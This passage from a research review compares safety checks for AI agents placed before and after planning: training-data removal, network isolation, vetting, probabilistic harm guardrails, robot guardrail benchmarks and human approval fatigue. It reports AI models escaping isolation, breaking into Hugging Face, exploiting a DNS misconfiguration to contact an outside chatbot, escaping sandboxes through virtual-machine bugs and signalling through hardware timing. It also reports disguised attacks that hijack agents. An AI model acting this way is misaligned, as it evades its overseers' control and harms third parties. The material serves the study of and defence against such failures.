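- **Boxing** keeps the system in an environment where it has as little contact with the outside world as possible.
- **Incentive methods** arrange that environment so that cooperating is in the system's own interest.
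- **Stunting** limits the system's abilities or the information it receives.
- **Tripwires** test the system without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses a boundary.

Boxing and stunting are gates because the developer decides what the system can reach or do before it plans anything. Incentive methods involve no check. A tripwire usually fires after the system has done something or revealed an ability, so it is a filter only if it catches an attempt before the attempt takes effect.

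According to Danaher's summary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Bostrom argues for acting early because people may no longer be able to constrain an AI once it is superintelligent. This is a reason to install controls early, but it doesn't favor gates over filters, since a developer can install either before the system becomes dangerous.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried a form of stunting with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained with that material included solved 90.5%.

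Moonshot had good reason to act before release, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and whoever runs it can switch off any filter around it. Refusals had also proved weak in the model's predecessor, Kimi K3. Government testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to TechInformed.

The removal still had little effect. K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks, so further training without the cuts would have added 90.5 − 33.3 = 57.2 percentage points. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. One likely reason is that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, and leaving material out of later training cannot erase what K3 had already learned. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) also describes much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task, and a model that gets better at programming in general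 probably gets better at exploiting programs too.

K3 may have been an accidental case of removal. The Decoder suggests that K3 learned largely from the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models, as a US official had alleged. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so those outputs would have contained little about such attacks. That would explain why K3 did well on general tests but failed all 41 tasks that involved taking control of the software that runs web code in Chrome. If this explanation is right, missing data held back a dangerous skill, but the jump to 81% on Moonshot's test suggests that later training can make up much of the difference.

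### Withholding the network

A developer can also leave a model's skills intact but limit what it can access. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* points out that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had to strengthen its access limits after the break-in.

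A smaller breach followed on 20 September. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes an agent working on a training task involving search. The agent exploited a misconfigured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

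Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI now trains its advanced AI models on a stored copy of the web. A model can still practise searching, but nothing it does reaches a real website. Three barriers enforce the separation: a sandbox, a virtual machine around it, and a boundary that cuts the computing cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also had its strongest models try to break out. Some escaped their sandboxes through bugs in the virtual machines, and others passed messages between isolated machines by manipulating hardware timing. OpenAI fixed the flaws and contributed patches to the Linux kernel and other shared software. Full isolation isn't feasible yet because some monitoring and testing need outside connections.

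A barrier that withholds access works without interpreting the model's plan, so the model can't get past it with a persuasive explanation. But the model can attack the barrier, and is more likely to succeed if it is better at hacking. The barrier therefore needs constant testing, and monitoring in case the tests miss something.

### Reviewing a model before wider use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outside users. Before a model moves to the next stage, reviewers assess the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may withhold it if the evidence is insufficient. This review applies to the planner itself. One approval covers thousands of future tasks, and reviewers make their assessment without seeing any of the requests or plans.

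The reviewers do have evidence from tests of the model's behaviour. Before staff can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around security limits and how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour. OpenAI also replays past sessions from its coding tool, Codex, to see how the new model would have acted. These tests are better evidence than a request alone, but they can't cover every situation that will come up in use.

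During research, before a model passes the review, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once staff use the model, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's training, classifiers and monitoring. Staff who use Codex must generally also run Auto-Review, a filter that returns risky-looking operations to the user. OpenAI thus uses its strictest gates on the least tested models, then replaces some of them with filters to make the models useful.

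OpenAI wants to move part of this decision even earlier. Its September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, call for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The check would then apply when a model acquires an ability as well as when it uses one.

### Giving risky abilities to vetted users

Removing a skill from a model removes it for everyone. OpenAI notes that the abilities that let defenders find and fix software flaws also help attackers exploit them. The problem became pressing with Astra, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

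OpenAI offers its most sensitive abilities only to people it has vetted, through a programme for cyber defenders called Daybreak and a life-science model called Rosalind. Access depends on who is asking. Approved specialists keep the full ability, but people who cannot pass the vetting lose it even if their work is harmless.

Vetting offers little protection once a user has access. An approved researcher can misuse the model, and a thief can take over an approved account. Vetting also does not address harm that starts with the model, as happened at Hugging Face, where no malicious user was involved. It also requires the developer to run the model on its own servers, so Moonshot could not have used it for downloadable weights.

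### Rejecting actions by their probability of harm

A harm estimate works after planning and leaves the planner's abilities intact. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that estimates how likely an action is to cause harm and applies a simple rule:

reject action a if P(harm | a, context, data) > C

C is the highest acceptable risk. The actual risk depends on how the world works, which the checker doesn't know. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of them correct. Averaging their estimates can hide a correct warning from a minority, but following the most pessimistic member means acting on even absurd theories. Their guardrail uses the most pessimistic estimate from the theories that are still plausible.

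To decide which theories are plausible, the checker gives each one a starting probability, called a prior, and updates it as data arrive. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable, with updated probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. It keeps theory n if

pₙ ≥ α × (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

A smaller α keeps more theories. Let K be the set of theories it keeps, and let τ* be the true theory. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of τ*, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

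P(harm | a, τ*) ≤ the highest P(harm | a, τ) among the theories τ in K

and this holds at every step. So if every theory in K puts the risk at or below C, the true risk is also at or below C, except with probability δ.

Suppose an agent proposes deleting an old branch from the shared server, and the highest acceptable risk is C = 0.10. The checker considers four theories about how the team treats old branches, each with a prior of 0.25. After some data, they stand as follows:

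| Theory | Updated probability | Risk of harm from deleting |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Old branches are abandoned | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| 2. People keep their own copies | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 3. People often return to old branches | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 4. The release system depends on them | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The average risk, weighted by probability, is 0.007 + 0.004 + 0.024 + 0.018 = 0.053. A guardrail that used the average would allow the deletion.

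For the cautious guardrail, let δ = 0.2, so the bound holds with at least 80% probability. Then α must be below 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and the checker uses 0.04. Theories 1 and 2 pass easily. Theory 3 also passes because 0.08 is more than 0.04 × 0.98 ≈ 0.039, but theory 4 fails because 0.02 is less than 0.04 × 1 = 0.04. The highest risk among the remaining theories is 0.30, so the guardrail rejects the deletion.

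Theories 1 and 2 together have a 90% probability, and under either one the rejection is a false block. Requiring more certainty makes the guardrail even stricter. For the bound to hold with 99% probability, α must be below 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, so Theory 4 remains included and the bound rises to 0.90.

### What the bound assumes

The guarantee requires the true theory to be among the candidates, with a prior above zero. If the checker's candidates omit the possibility that the release system uses old branches, caution about the other three theories will not help. The checker must also be able to calculate the probabilities, which is feasible for four theories but not for detailed theories of a company or a society. Finally, harm must be a yes-or-no event that the data provide information about. Bengio and colleagues leave producing such data to future work.

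The bound does not require observations to be independent of one another, which matters because an agent's earlier actions affect what it observes later. A simpler version does assume independence. That version holds only after enough data have arrived, and the theorem does not specify how much.

They tested the guardrail on a game with ten possible actions and a hidden rule for rewards. The agent's goal conflicted with safety because a reward above a certain level set off an explosion that ended the game. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which kept both explosions and rewards low. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average.

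This result is less encouraging than it sounds. The hidden rule was one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities with equal prior probability, so the guarantee is meaningful only if α is below 1/1,024, or about 0.001. The intermediate settings that balanced safety and reward were therefore probably too high to carry any guarantee. The choice of C also matters. Even a guardrail with access to the hidden rule often let the agent die at C = 0.1, since a 10% risk on each of 25 actions gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

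Because this game has only ten actions, the guardrail could check them all before each choice, like a preemptive shield. For an agent that writes text or code, it would have to filter the agent's output instead.

### Demanding a guarantee from a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues set a more general standard in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their gatekeeper has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier checks whether the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model. A formal proof would be the strongest result, but they also accept a bound on the probability of failure. Bengio and colleagues present their guardrail as a possible verifier for this design.

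The verifier can check single actions, as a filter does, or a whole policy before anyone uses it. Checking a whole policy would be a gate like OpenAI's review, but with a guarantee in place of test results. Either way, the guarantee covers only what the world model includes. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, though not the whole world, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. Shields in reinforcement learning already meet this standard for systems as simple as a water tank.

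For more general agents, *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a mathematical limit on guardrails that decide whether a computer may run a given program. If "dangerous" depends on what the program does, no algorithm can block every dangerous program and allow all the others, because such an algorithm would solve a problem that no algorithm can solve for all programs. The paper also proves that no finite list of forbidden programs can cover all the dangerous ones.

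Despite the paper's title, the theorem does not rule out a gatekeeper that requires proof of safety. Such a gatekeeper can avoid misses by blocking every program that lacks a proof. The theorem implies that it will also block some safe programs, but not how many in practice. The number might be small for agents restricted to simple, well-understood tools.

The world model is the harder obstacle. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. Filters in current products, such as Claude Code's auto mode, rely on a model's judgement, and their error rates have been measured but not provably bounded. Caper avoids much of the need for prediction by running actions in a sandbox first, but only for actions that the system can try out and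 undo.

### Removing an ability or judging its use

The best argument for removal is that no prompt can make a model use knowledge it doesn't have. This applies only if the knowledge is actually missing, and K3.1 Pro kept most of the skill that Moonshot tried to reduce. Users can also train an open model further and restore what the developer left out.

The usual objection is that removing capabilities also removes legitimate uses. K3.1 Pro is only weak evidence on this. It scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, so it can still program well after the removal. But that comparison doesn't include the uncut version, and a coding test may not reveal losses in defensive security work, which overlaps most with attacks.

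A harm estimate can preserve those uses because it can allow a security team to attack its own test server and block the same attack on a hospital. This requires the estimate to distinguish the two cases, and if the world model is wrong, the system can approve the hospital attack with high confidence. The cautious bound reduces this risk by blocking more, including some of the legitimate uses the estimate was meant to preserve.

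The choice often depends on who runs the model. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can leave a capability in place, vet users and filter actions. Once the weights are public, the developer can rely only on changes made before release, and even those may not last.

The reading group's summary of Bostrom adds that an unrestricted AI may overtake a restricted one. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same hacking tasks, more than K3.1 Pro solved after its hacking ability was cut. An attacker could download V4.1-Flash instead, so removing hacking ability from one developer's model does little to reduce what is freely available.

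## Which placement stops more harm in tests, and at what cost in time and refused work?

To find out whether a check works better before or after planning, researchers have to test the same checker in both positions and change nothing else. The clearest such test comes from Wang and colleagues' October 2026 benchmark of guardrails (external safety checks) for simulated household robots.

### The same checker before and after planning

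The benchmark has 300 unsafe and 300 safe tasks in more than 80 simulated floor plans. The unsafe tasks cover ten kinds of danger, such as fire, electric shock and poisoning. Wang and colleagues disguised the unsafe requests with five attacks. Some used fixed templates or innocent-sounding wording, and others searched automatically for wording that would get the planner to comply. The planner, either GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.2, turned each request into a list of simple actions. A miss meant the checker never intervened. Wang and colleagues counted harm separately, because a robot may fail to carry out a dangerous plan.

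In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested two checkers, both before planning and on finished plans. Llama Guard 3 Vision ("Llama Guard" below) is a safety classifier for chatbot conversations about images. EMBGuard, which they built for robots, judges whether an action is dangerous in a pictured scene. The table gives the results with GPT-4o as the planner when the checkers received only text.

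| Checker and position | Attacks missed | Attacks ending in harm | Safe tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | – | 47.7% | – |
| Llama Guard before planning | 40.0% | 20.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard after planning | 44.4% | 21.2% | 21.7% |
| EMBGuard before planning | 33.1% | 19.7% | 18.1% |
| EMBGuard after planning | 38.0% | 19.6% | 31.1% |

EMBGuard's 18.1% comes from the runs with DeepSeek-V3.2, where the figure after planning was 26.8%. A gate checks only the request, so the choice of planner should hardly affect how often it blocks one wrongly. Llama Guard's rate before planning, for example, was 2.7% with both planners.

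Both checkers more than halved the harm, and their placement made almost no difference. Each configuration faced about 1,500 attacked tasks, so a gap of one percentage point could easily be chance. Placement affected false blocks much more. Llama Guard stopped about 8 of the 300 safe tasks when it ran before planning and 65 when it ran after. The robot completed 64.8% of the safe tasks without a guardrail and 53.0% with Llama Guard checking its plans.

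Outside a benchmark, false blocks matter even more because most requests to a household robot are harmless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are attacks. At the rates in the table, Llama Guard as a gate would stop 6 attacks and about 27 harmless requests. As a filter, it would stop 5 or 6 attacks and about 215 harmless requests. *StepShield* (2026) makes a similar calculation for software agents. Its best checker caught 95.4% of the runs that went wrong and had a false alarm rate of 5.6%. With 8.1% of runs going wrong, only about 60% of its alarms were correct.

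Miss rates varied less from attack to attack when the check came after planning, an advantage the averages don't show. Llama Guard missed 14.8% to 67.2% of the attempts before planning, depending on the attack, and 40.6% to 48.5% after. EMBGuard missed 7.7% to 64.7% before and 34.6% to 43.4% after. This is probably because a disguise changes the request, but a plan that causes the harm still has to contain the harmful steps.

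The highest harm rate matters if attackers can choose the method that works best. When Llama Guard was a gate, the most damaging of the five attacks ended in harm 32.7% of the time. When it was a filter, the highest rate for any attack was 24.0%. For EMBGuard, the highest rates were 35.4% as a gate and 22.8% as a filter. The filters also had the lower maximum when DeepSeek-V3.2 was the planner. In this benchmark, the gates interfered less with harmless work, but the filters allowed less harm under the most damaging attack.

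### Placement or training?

Wang and colleagues suggest that checkers raise more false alarms on plans because action verbs look riskier out of context. A plan for making toast may include picking up a knife and switching on an appliance. That would be a real disadvantage of checking plans, but the false alarms may also come from checkers having had too little training on plans.

Results from chatbots support the second explanation. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024) reports that the model missed 37.7% of users' harmful prompts but only 8.4% of chatbots' harmful responses. Its false alarm rate was 5.2% for prompts and 1.6% for responses. The developers attribute the difference to the ambiguity of prompts that combine text with an image. The same model was therefore better at the later check than at the earlier one when it read chat responses, but worse when it read robot plans.

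Llama Guard 3, a related text-only model, performed almost the same on prompts and responses. On one test set in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), it missed 34.9% of harmful prompts and 35.6% of harmful responses, with false alarm rates of 4.4% and 3.5%. These three results are inconsistent, so they don't support a general rule that checking early causes fewer false blocks.

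Llama Guard's accuracy also depends on the kind of violation, and a model that recognizes harmful conversation may not recognize a harmful tool call. When *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) used Llama Guard 3 to judge the behaviour of software agents, the model missed 15% of a curated set of violations and 46% of cases in which planted instructions had hijacked an agent. Its false-block rates were 9% and 10%, respectively.

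EMBGuard was also tested outside its usual conditions. Choi and colleagues trained it on 15,100 pairs, each combining an image with a single action. From these it can learn that watering a plant is dangerous when a power strip lies underneath and harmless when there isn't one. The text-only test removed the image and replaced the single action with a request or a whole plan.

Restoring the image made both checkers miss more attacks in both positions. EMBGuard's miss rate rose from 33.1% to 64.1% before planning and from 38.0% to 66.2% after. Its false blocks after planning fell from 31.1% to 19.4%. Wang and colleagues think the ordinary household contents of the image may have diluted the warning signs in the text. Restoring the image changed miss rates far more than moving the checker did.

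### Four guardrails that differ in more than placement

Wang and colleagues also tested four guardrails, each in a single position. The times in the table are what each guardrail added per safe task with GPT-4o as the planner, excluding the planner's and simulator's time. The false-block figures are from the runs with DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Guardrail | What it checks | Harm with GPT-4o | Harm with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Safe tasks stopped | Its own time |
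|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADRA | The request | 13.4% | 24.6% | 5.7% | 9.7 s |
| RoboGuard | The plan | 23.9% | 23.7% | 3.3% | 7.6 s |
| AgentSpec | Each action | 35.6% | 31.6% | 3.7% | 0.0 s |
| RoboSafe | Each action | 5.8% | 15.1% | 74.9% | 22.8 s |

**RoboSafe** allowed the least harm. Before each action, a model looks up similar past cases and writes short logical conditions, such as whether the robot is holding a fork. A program then tests them. A second check covers the order and timing of actions, and can require the robot to remove a fork from the microwave before switching it on, or to turn off a stove within two steps of turning it on. If the robot is about to break such a rule, RoboSafe inserts the missing action.

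With GPT-4o as the planner, only 5.8% of attacks ended in harm, but RoboSafe also stopped 91.0% of the safe tasks. It intervened in 92.8% of the attacked tasks, so it did little better than a checker that stops nine tasks in ten at random. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it intervened in 77.5% of the attacked tasks and 74.9% of the safe ones. Its low harm rate is therefore poor evidence in favor of checking each action.

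The developers' own results are very different. *RoboSafe* (2025) reports that robots with the guardrail completed 89.0% of safe tasks and carried out 4.8% of dangerous ones. Both tests used the same simulator, the same collection of tasks and GPT-4o as the planner, so the difference probably comes from how each team set up the robot or the guardrail. The paper also reports a run time of 0.15 seconds, compared with 0.13 without RoboSafe. That is very short for a call to the model that writes the conditions, so the figure may leave out that step. Until someone explains these differences, neither set of results is a reliable guide to how RoboSafe would perform elsewhere.

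**MADRA** is a gate in which several models debate whether a request is safe, while another model scores their arguments for logic, evidence, clarity and attention to risks. If the models don't agree within a fixed number of rounds, a majority vote decides. Wang, Zhao and Zhang (2025) found that the models agreed immediately on 62% of instructions and within three rounds on 95%. In their tests, MADRA refused over 90% of unsafe tasks, and its false-block rate ranged from 7.9% to 28.2% depending on the underlying model.

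In the benchmark, MADRA missed 22.1% of attacks when GPT-4o was the planner and 47.9% when DeepSeek-V3.2 was, and its miss rate was higher with DeepSeek-V3.2 for all five attacks. A change in the debating models or variation between runs seems a more likely cause than the one Wang and colleagues suggest, which is that attacks tuned to each planner produced different requests. Different requests can explain only part of the increase. Llama Guard, which read requests before planning, missed almost the same share of each attack under both planners, which suggests that most of the requests were the same or very similar.

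**RoboGuard** uses software to check a robot's plan against precise safety constraints and substitute a safe plan if it breaks them. A model that never receives the user's request writes the constraints from a few general safety rules and a map of the robot's surroundings. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), RoboGuard reduced the success rate of one automated attack from 92.3% to 2.3% in simulation. On a real wheeled robot, it stopped all 35 attacks. It didn't interfere with any safe tasks, but only ten were tested.

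Repeating the check helped in one RoboGuard case. An attacker told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The robot's map showed no people at first, so RoboGuard allowed it to explore. Once a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard added a constraint that kept the robot away from them.

RoboGuard did much worse in the household benchmark, where it missed 82.1% of attacks. Ravichandran and colleagues had given it three rules, on privacy, physical harm to people and hazardous areas, which may not cover many household dangers. Even so, it reduced harm by more than the miss rate implies. Harm fell from 47.7% to 23.9%, although intervening in 17.9% of tasks could have lowered it only to 29.8%. The extra reduction probably came from tasks that counted as misses even though RoboGuard had changed the plan, since Wang and colleagues credit its replanning with steering the robot away from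 harm.

**AgentSpec** compares each action with handwritten rules. It took almost no time and rarely interfered with safe tasks, but it prevented the least harm. RoboGuard and AgentSpec both act after planning and stopped under 4% of safe tasks, so acting after planning does not have to block as many safe tasks as Llama Guard and EMBGuard did.

### Harmless requests and software agents

The benchmark has other limits. Both planning models are well behind today's best, and a newer planner might refuse more attacks or write plans that are easier to judge. All the tests ran in simulation. For tasks without a defined end state, GPT-4o judged whether the harm had occurred.

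The choice of tasks matters more for comparing the two positions. Each unsafe task starts from a harmful request, so a good enough gate could in principle stop all of them. A gate that only accepts or refuses requests cannot catch a harmful plan that comes from a harmless request, such as "clean up old branches".

In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested that second situation with an agent that operates a desktop computer. They kept 45 ordinary instructions unchanged but altered the computer so that the easiest way to finish each task would do damage. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, and the agent should preserve the browser's other history. Without a guardrail, the agent finished 62.2% of the tasks safely and 37.8% unsafely. The household benchmark leaves out such cases, so it favours gates more than a test of everyday mistakes would.

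No published test appears to use the same checker before and after planning on the same software-agent tasks. The closest is *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a deployed system that uses one model to classify both users' requests and agents' final replies. But a reply is not a plan, and the agent may have acted before writing it. *PIPES* (2026) compares checks on the data an agent receives with checks on the tool calls it proposes, but uses different methods at the two points. In the Progent experiment described earlier, removing tools beforehand let through more attacks than checking each call, but the kind of decision changed as well as its placement.

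A fair test would include tasks where the danger lies in the request and tasks where it lies in the plan. It would also train the checker on both requests and plans, and adjust it to stop the same share of harmless tasks before planning as after. Any remaining difference in harm would then be much easier to attribute to placement.

### Replanning after a veto

In the household benchmark, Llama Guard and EMBGuard had no way to request a safer plan. Other filters, such as Claude Code's auto mode, explain the veto and let the agent try again. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the agent either gives up after a veto or proposes a new tool call, which the checker also inspects.

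An agent revising its plan may replace one unsafe action with another. This didn't happen in any of the 31 revisions in *RAIL Guard* (2026), but with so few revisions, the true rate could still be as high as 9%. Across the conditions tested, the share of safe behaviour rose from 89.4% to 92.9%, while the agents completed between 34% and 38% of their tasks.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan allowed two retries after a veto and found little benefit. Unsafe completions fell from 17 of the 45 tasks to 15, and safe completions stayed at 28. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another, but it also halted a run that had previously succeeded. Its main weakness was failing to recognize danger, since feedback can't improve a plan that the guardrail mistakenly approves. It classified 79.9% of individual actions correctly across their whole test set, but only 50.0% of those from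 these altered tasks.

Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) report better results in *Guardian Agent Bench* for the guardrail made by their company, Vectara. With up to two retries, it corrected 30 of 151 runs that had failed and spoiled only 2 of 429 that had succeeded. Many of the failures were ordinary mistakes, such as leaving out a required tool call or using a wrong date format, so the result is better evidence of reliability than of harm prevention. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both ran the guardrail and graded the agents, which may have favoured corrections that this model preferred.

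Even a correct veto can lead an agent to leave harmless work undone. *AgentGuard* (2026) examined 300 runs of a coding agent. The guardrail improved safety in 129 of them, but in 55 runs the agent left some harmless work undone, often because it gave up on parts it could still have finished. Counting only vetoed actions would miss this lost work. A useful objection has to identify the unsafe part and state that the agent may continue with the rest of the task.

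### How early each check interrupts

Wang and colleagues measured how long a task had been running when a guardrail stopped it, as a share of the time the unguarded robot needed for the same task. Llama Guard stopped tasks at 2–6% of that time when it ran before planning and at 30–88% when it ran after. For EMBGuard, the ranges were 6–24% and 36–155%. Planning accounts for most of the difference, since a guardrail that checks finished plans cannot start until the planner is done.

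A gate before planning and a filter on the whole plan both act before the robot moves, so the filter's later interruption wastes time but doesn't by itself allow harm. AgentSpec and RoboSafe, which check single actions, stopped tasks after 51–115% and 86–261% of the unguarded time, respectively, and by then the robot had often carried out part of its plan. RoboGuard took up to 381% of the unguarded time because each rejected plan led to another round of planning.

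The first steps of a harmful plan may look the same as those of a harmless one, so stopping as early as possible isn't always right. *MobileGrail* (2026), which covers agents that operate phones, defines a window for intervention. It opens with the first action that no legitimate reading of the request can explain and closes with the action that would do the damage. For example, if an agent looks up a contact's number and later selects a different recipient for the message, the window opens at the wrong selection and closes when the agent sends the message. By this standard, a filter that waits for clear evidence can be as safe as one that intervenes at the first suspicion, provided it acts before the window closes.

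### A simple model of the delay

The average time until a task is either refused or ready to run depends on how long checking and planning take and how often the checker says no. For a gate, it is

g + (1 − b) × p

where g is the checking time, b the share of tasks the gate stops and p the planning time. Every task goes through the check, but only those that pass need a plan. For a filter, the average is

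p + f + v × R

where f is the checking time, v the share of plans the filter rejects and R the time for replanning, including another check. Every task needs a plan and a check, and some need a second plan.

Suppose planning takes 10 seconds, either check takes 0.5 seconds, the gate stops 5% of tasks before planning, and a rejected plan ends the task. The gate then takes an average of 0.5 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.0 seconds per task, while the filter, which checks finished plans, takes 10 + 0.5 = 10.5 seconds. The half-second difference is the planning time saved on the 5% of tasks that the gate stops.

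A slow gate quickly loses this advantage. With MADRA's 9.7 seconds, the average becomes 9.7 + 0.95 × 10 = 19.2 seconds. In general, the gate is faster only if

g < f + b × p + v × R

With the numbers above, it may take at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 second. MADRA would have to stop 92% of all tasks to match the filter. Wang, Zhao and Zhang therefore recommend it for infrequent, high-stakes decisions and consider it unsuitable for control loops that must react quickly.

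When a filter wrongly rejects a plan, replanning adds time. Suppose nearly all requests are harmless, the filter rejects 21.7% of plans, as Llama Guard did with safe tasks, and each round of planning and checking takes 10.5 seconds. If the second plan always passes, the average time per request rises to 10.5 + 0.217 × 10.5 ≈ 12.8 seconds. If each new plan faces the same 21.7% chance of rejection and the agent keeps trying, the average rises to 10.5 / (1 − 0.217) ≈ 13.4 seconds.

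The formula for the gate also counts every refusal as time saved, even when the refused task was harmless. If all the tasks in the stopped 5% were harmless and the user spent a minute rephrasing each one, the gate's average would rise by 0.05 × 60 = 3 seconds per task, from 10.0 to 13.0. Preventing false blocks may therefore save more time than speeding up the check in either position.

### Checking while the planner works

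A slow check on the request can run at the same time as planning, because it doesn't need the plan. Tasks that pass are ready when the slower of the two has finished, and a refusal cancels the planning. The average time is then

(1 − b) × max(g, p) + b × g

Running a 9.7-second check alongside 10 seconds of planning takes an average of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 9.7 ≈ 10.0 seconds per task, instead of 19.2 seconds when the check runs first. The planning for the 5% of tasks the system refuses goes unused, but harmless tasks take no longer than they would without the check.

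Running the check in parallel with planning works only if planning has no effects of its own. A household robot that writes its whole plan before moving can wait for the result. A coding agent usually runs commands while it works out what to do, so it would have to limit itself to harmless preparation until the check finished. Even reading a web page can expose it to planted instructions. A gate that decides which tools the planner may use gains less from running in parallel, because the planner needs the answer before it can plan properly.

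A filter can't run alongside planning in the same way, although it can check the first steps while the planner writes the rest. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that checks on a model's output generally add more overhead than checks on its input, because they have to wait for the output and process more data.

### Checking every action

A filter that checks single actions adds its delay to every action. If an agent makes n tool calls and each check takes f seconds, the checks add n × f seconds. Fifty calls with a half-second check add 25 seconds, while the Open Agent Passport's 53-millisecond check would add less than 3. For a robot already moving near a person, a slower check also requires more distance between them.

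More elaborate checkers can make this impractical. *ToolSafe* (2026) found that one guardrail built as an agent took about eight times as long per check as a single model and was much less accurate on general tool use. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) studied checkers that predict an action's consequences before judging it. The predictions helped with some models and environments but not others. They also required much more computation and could reduce the number of tasks completed.

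*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) avoids the repeated delay by checking only once, just before the agent sends its final reply. The checker then has the whole record of tool calls and results, and it can replace the reply if something went wrong. That protects the user from a harmful answer, but it comes too late to stop a tool call that deleted a shared branch or emailed a confidential file.

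## Who judges better at each point: a person, a fixed rule or a model?

The timing of a check determines what information is available, but a person, a fixed rule and a model can produce different verdicts from the same information. The best data on people come from coding agents, which ask users to approve both plans and individual actions.

### People reading plans and people reading prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of the prompts for single actions. The gap suggests that people engage more with plans, but it doesn't show that they are better at spotting danger in them. A user may reject a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem or adds needless work. A low rejection rate for single commands may also be correct, since most are harmless. If one command in a hundred deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would refuse 1%, which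 is less than the actual 3%.

More users step in over the quality of an agent's work than over danger. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than the user requested (51%). Only 34% had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. The question covered interventions during the work, not rejected plans, but a written plan can reveal the same three problems before the agent has changed anything.

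For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. Someone who refuses a command to delete a folder may object to any deletion or only to losing that folder. Rejecting a plan makes it clearer that the reviewer thinks the approach itself is wrong.

### A dangerous command among the prompts

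To measure how well people detect danger, researchers have to know which commands are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

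The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers stopped. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Researchers call this loss of attention **approval fatigue**. Each tester received only one dangerous command, so the decline is a difference between testers who saw it early and other testers who saw it late.

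Anthropic commissioned this study of its own product. The testers worked in a test environment, where they had nothing to lose if a project was destroyed, and they might read prompts more carefully in their own code. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A fair comparison would also count the harmless commands blocked in the same sessions. These limits make the size of the gap uncertain, but they would not easily reverse a result of 800 against 6.

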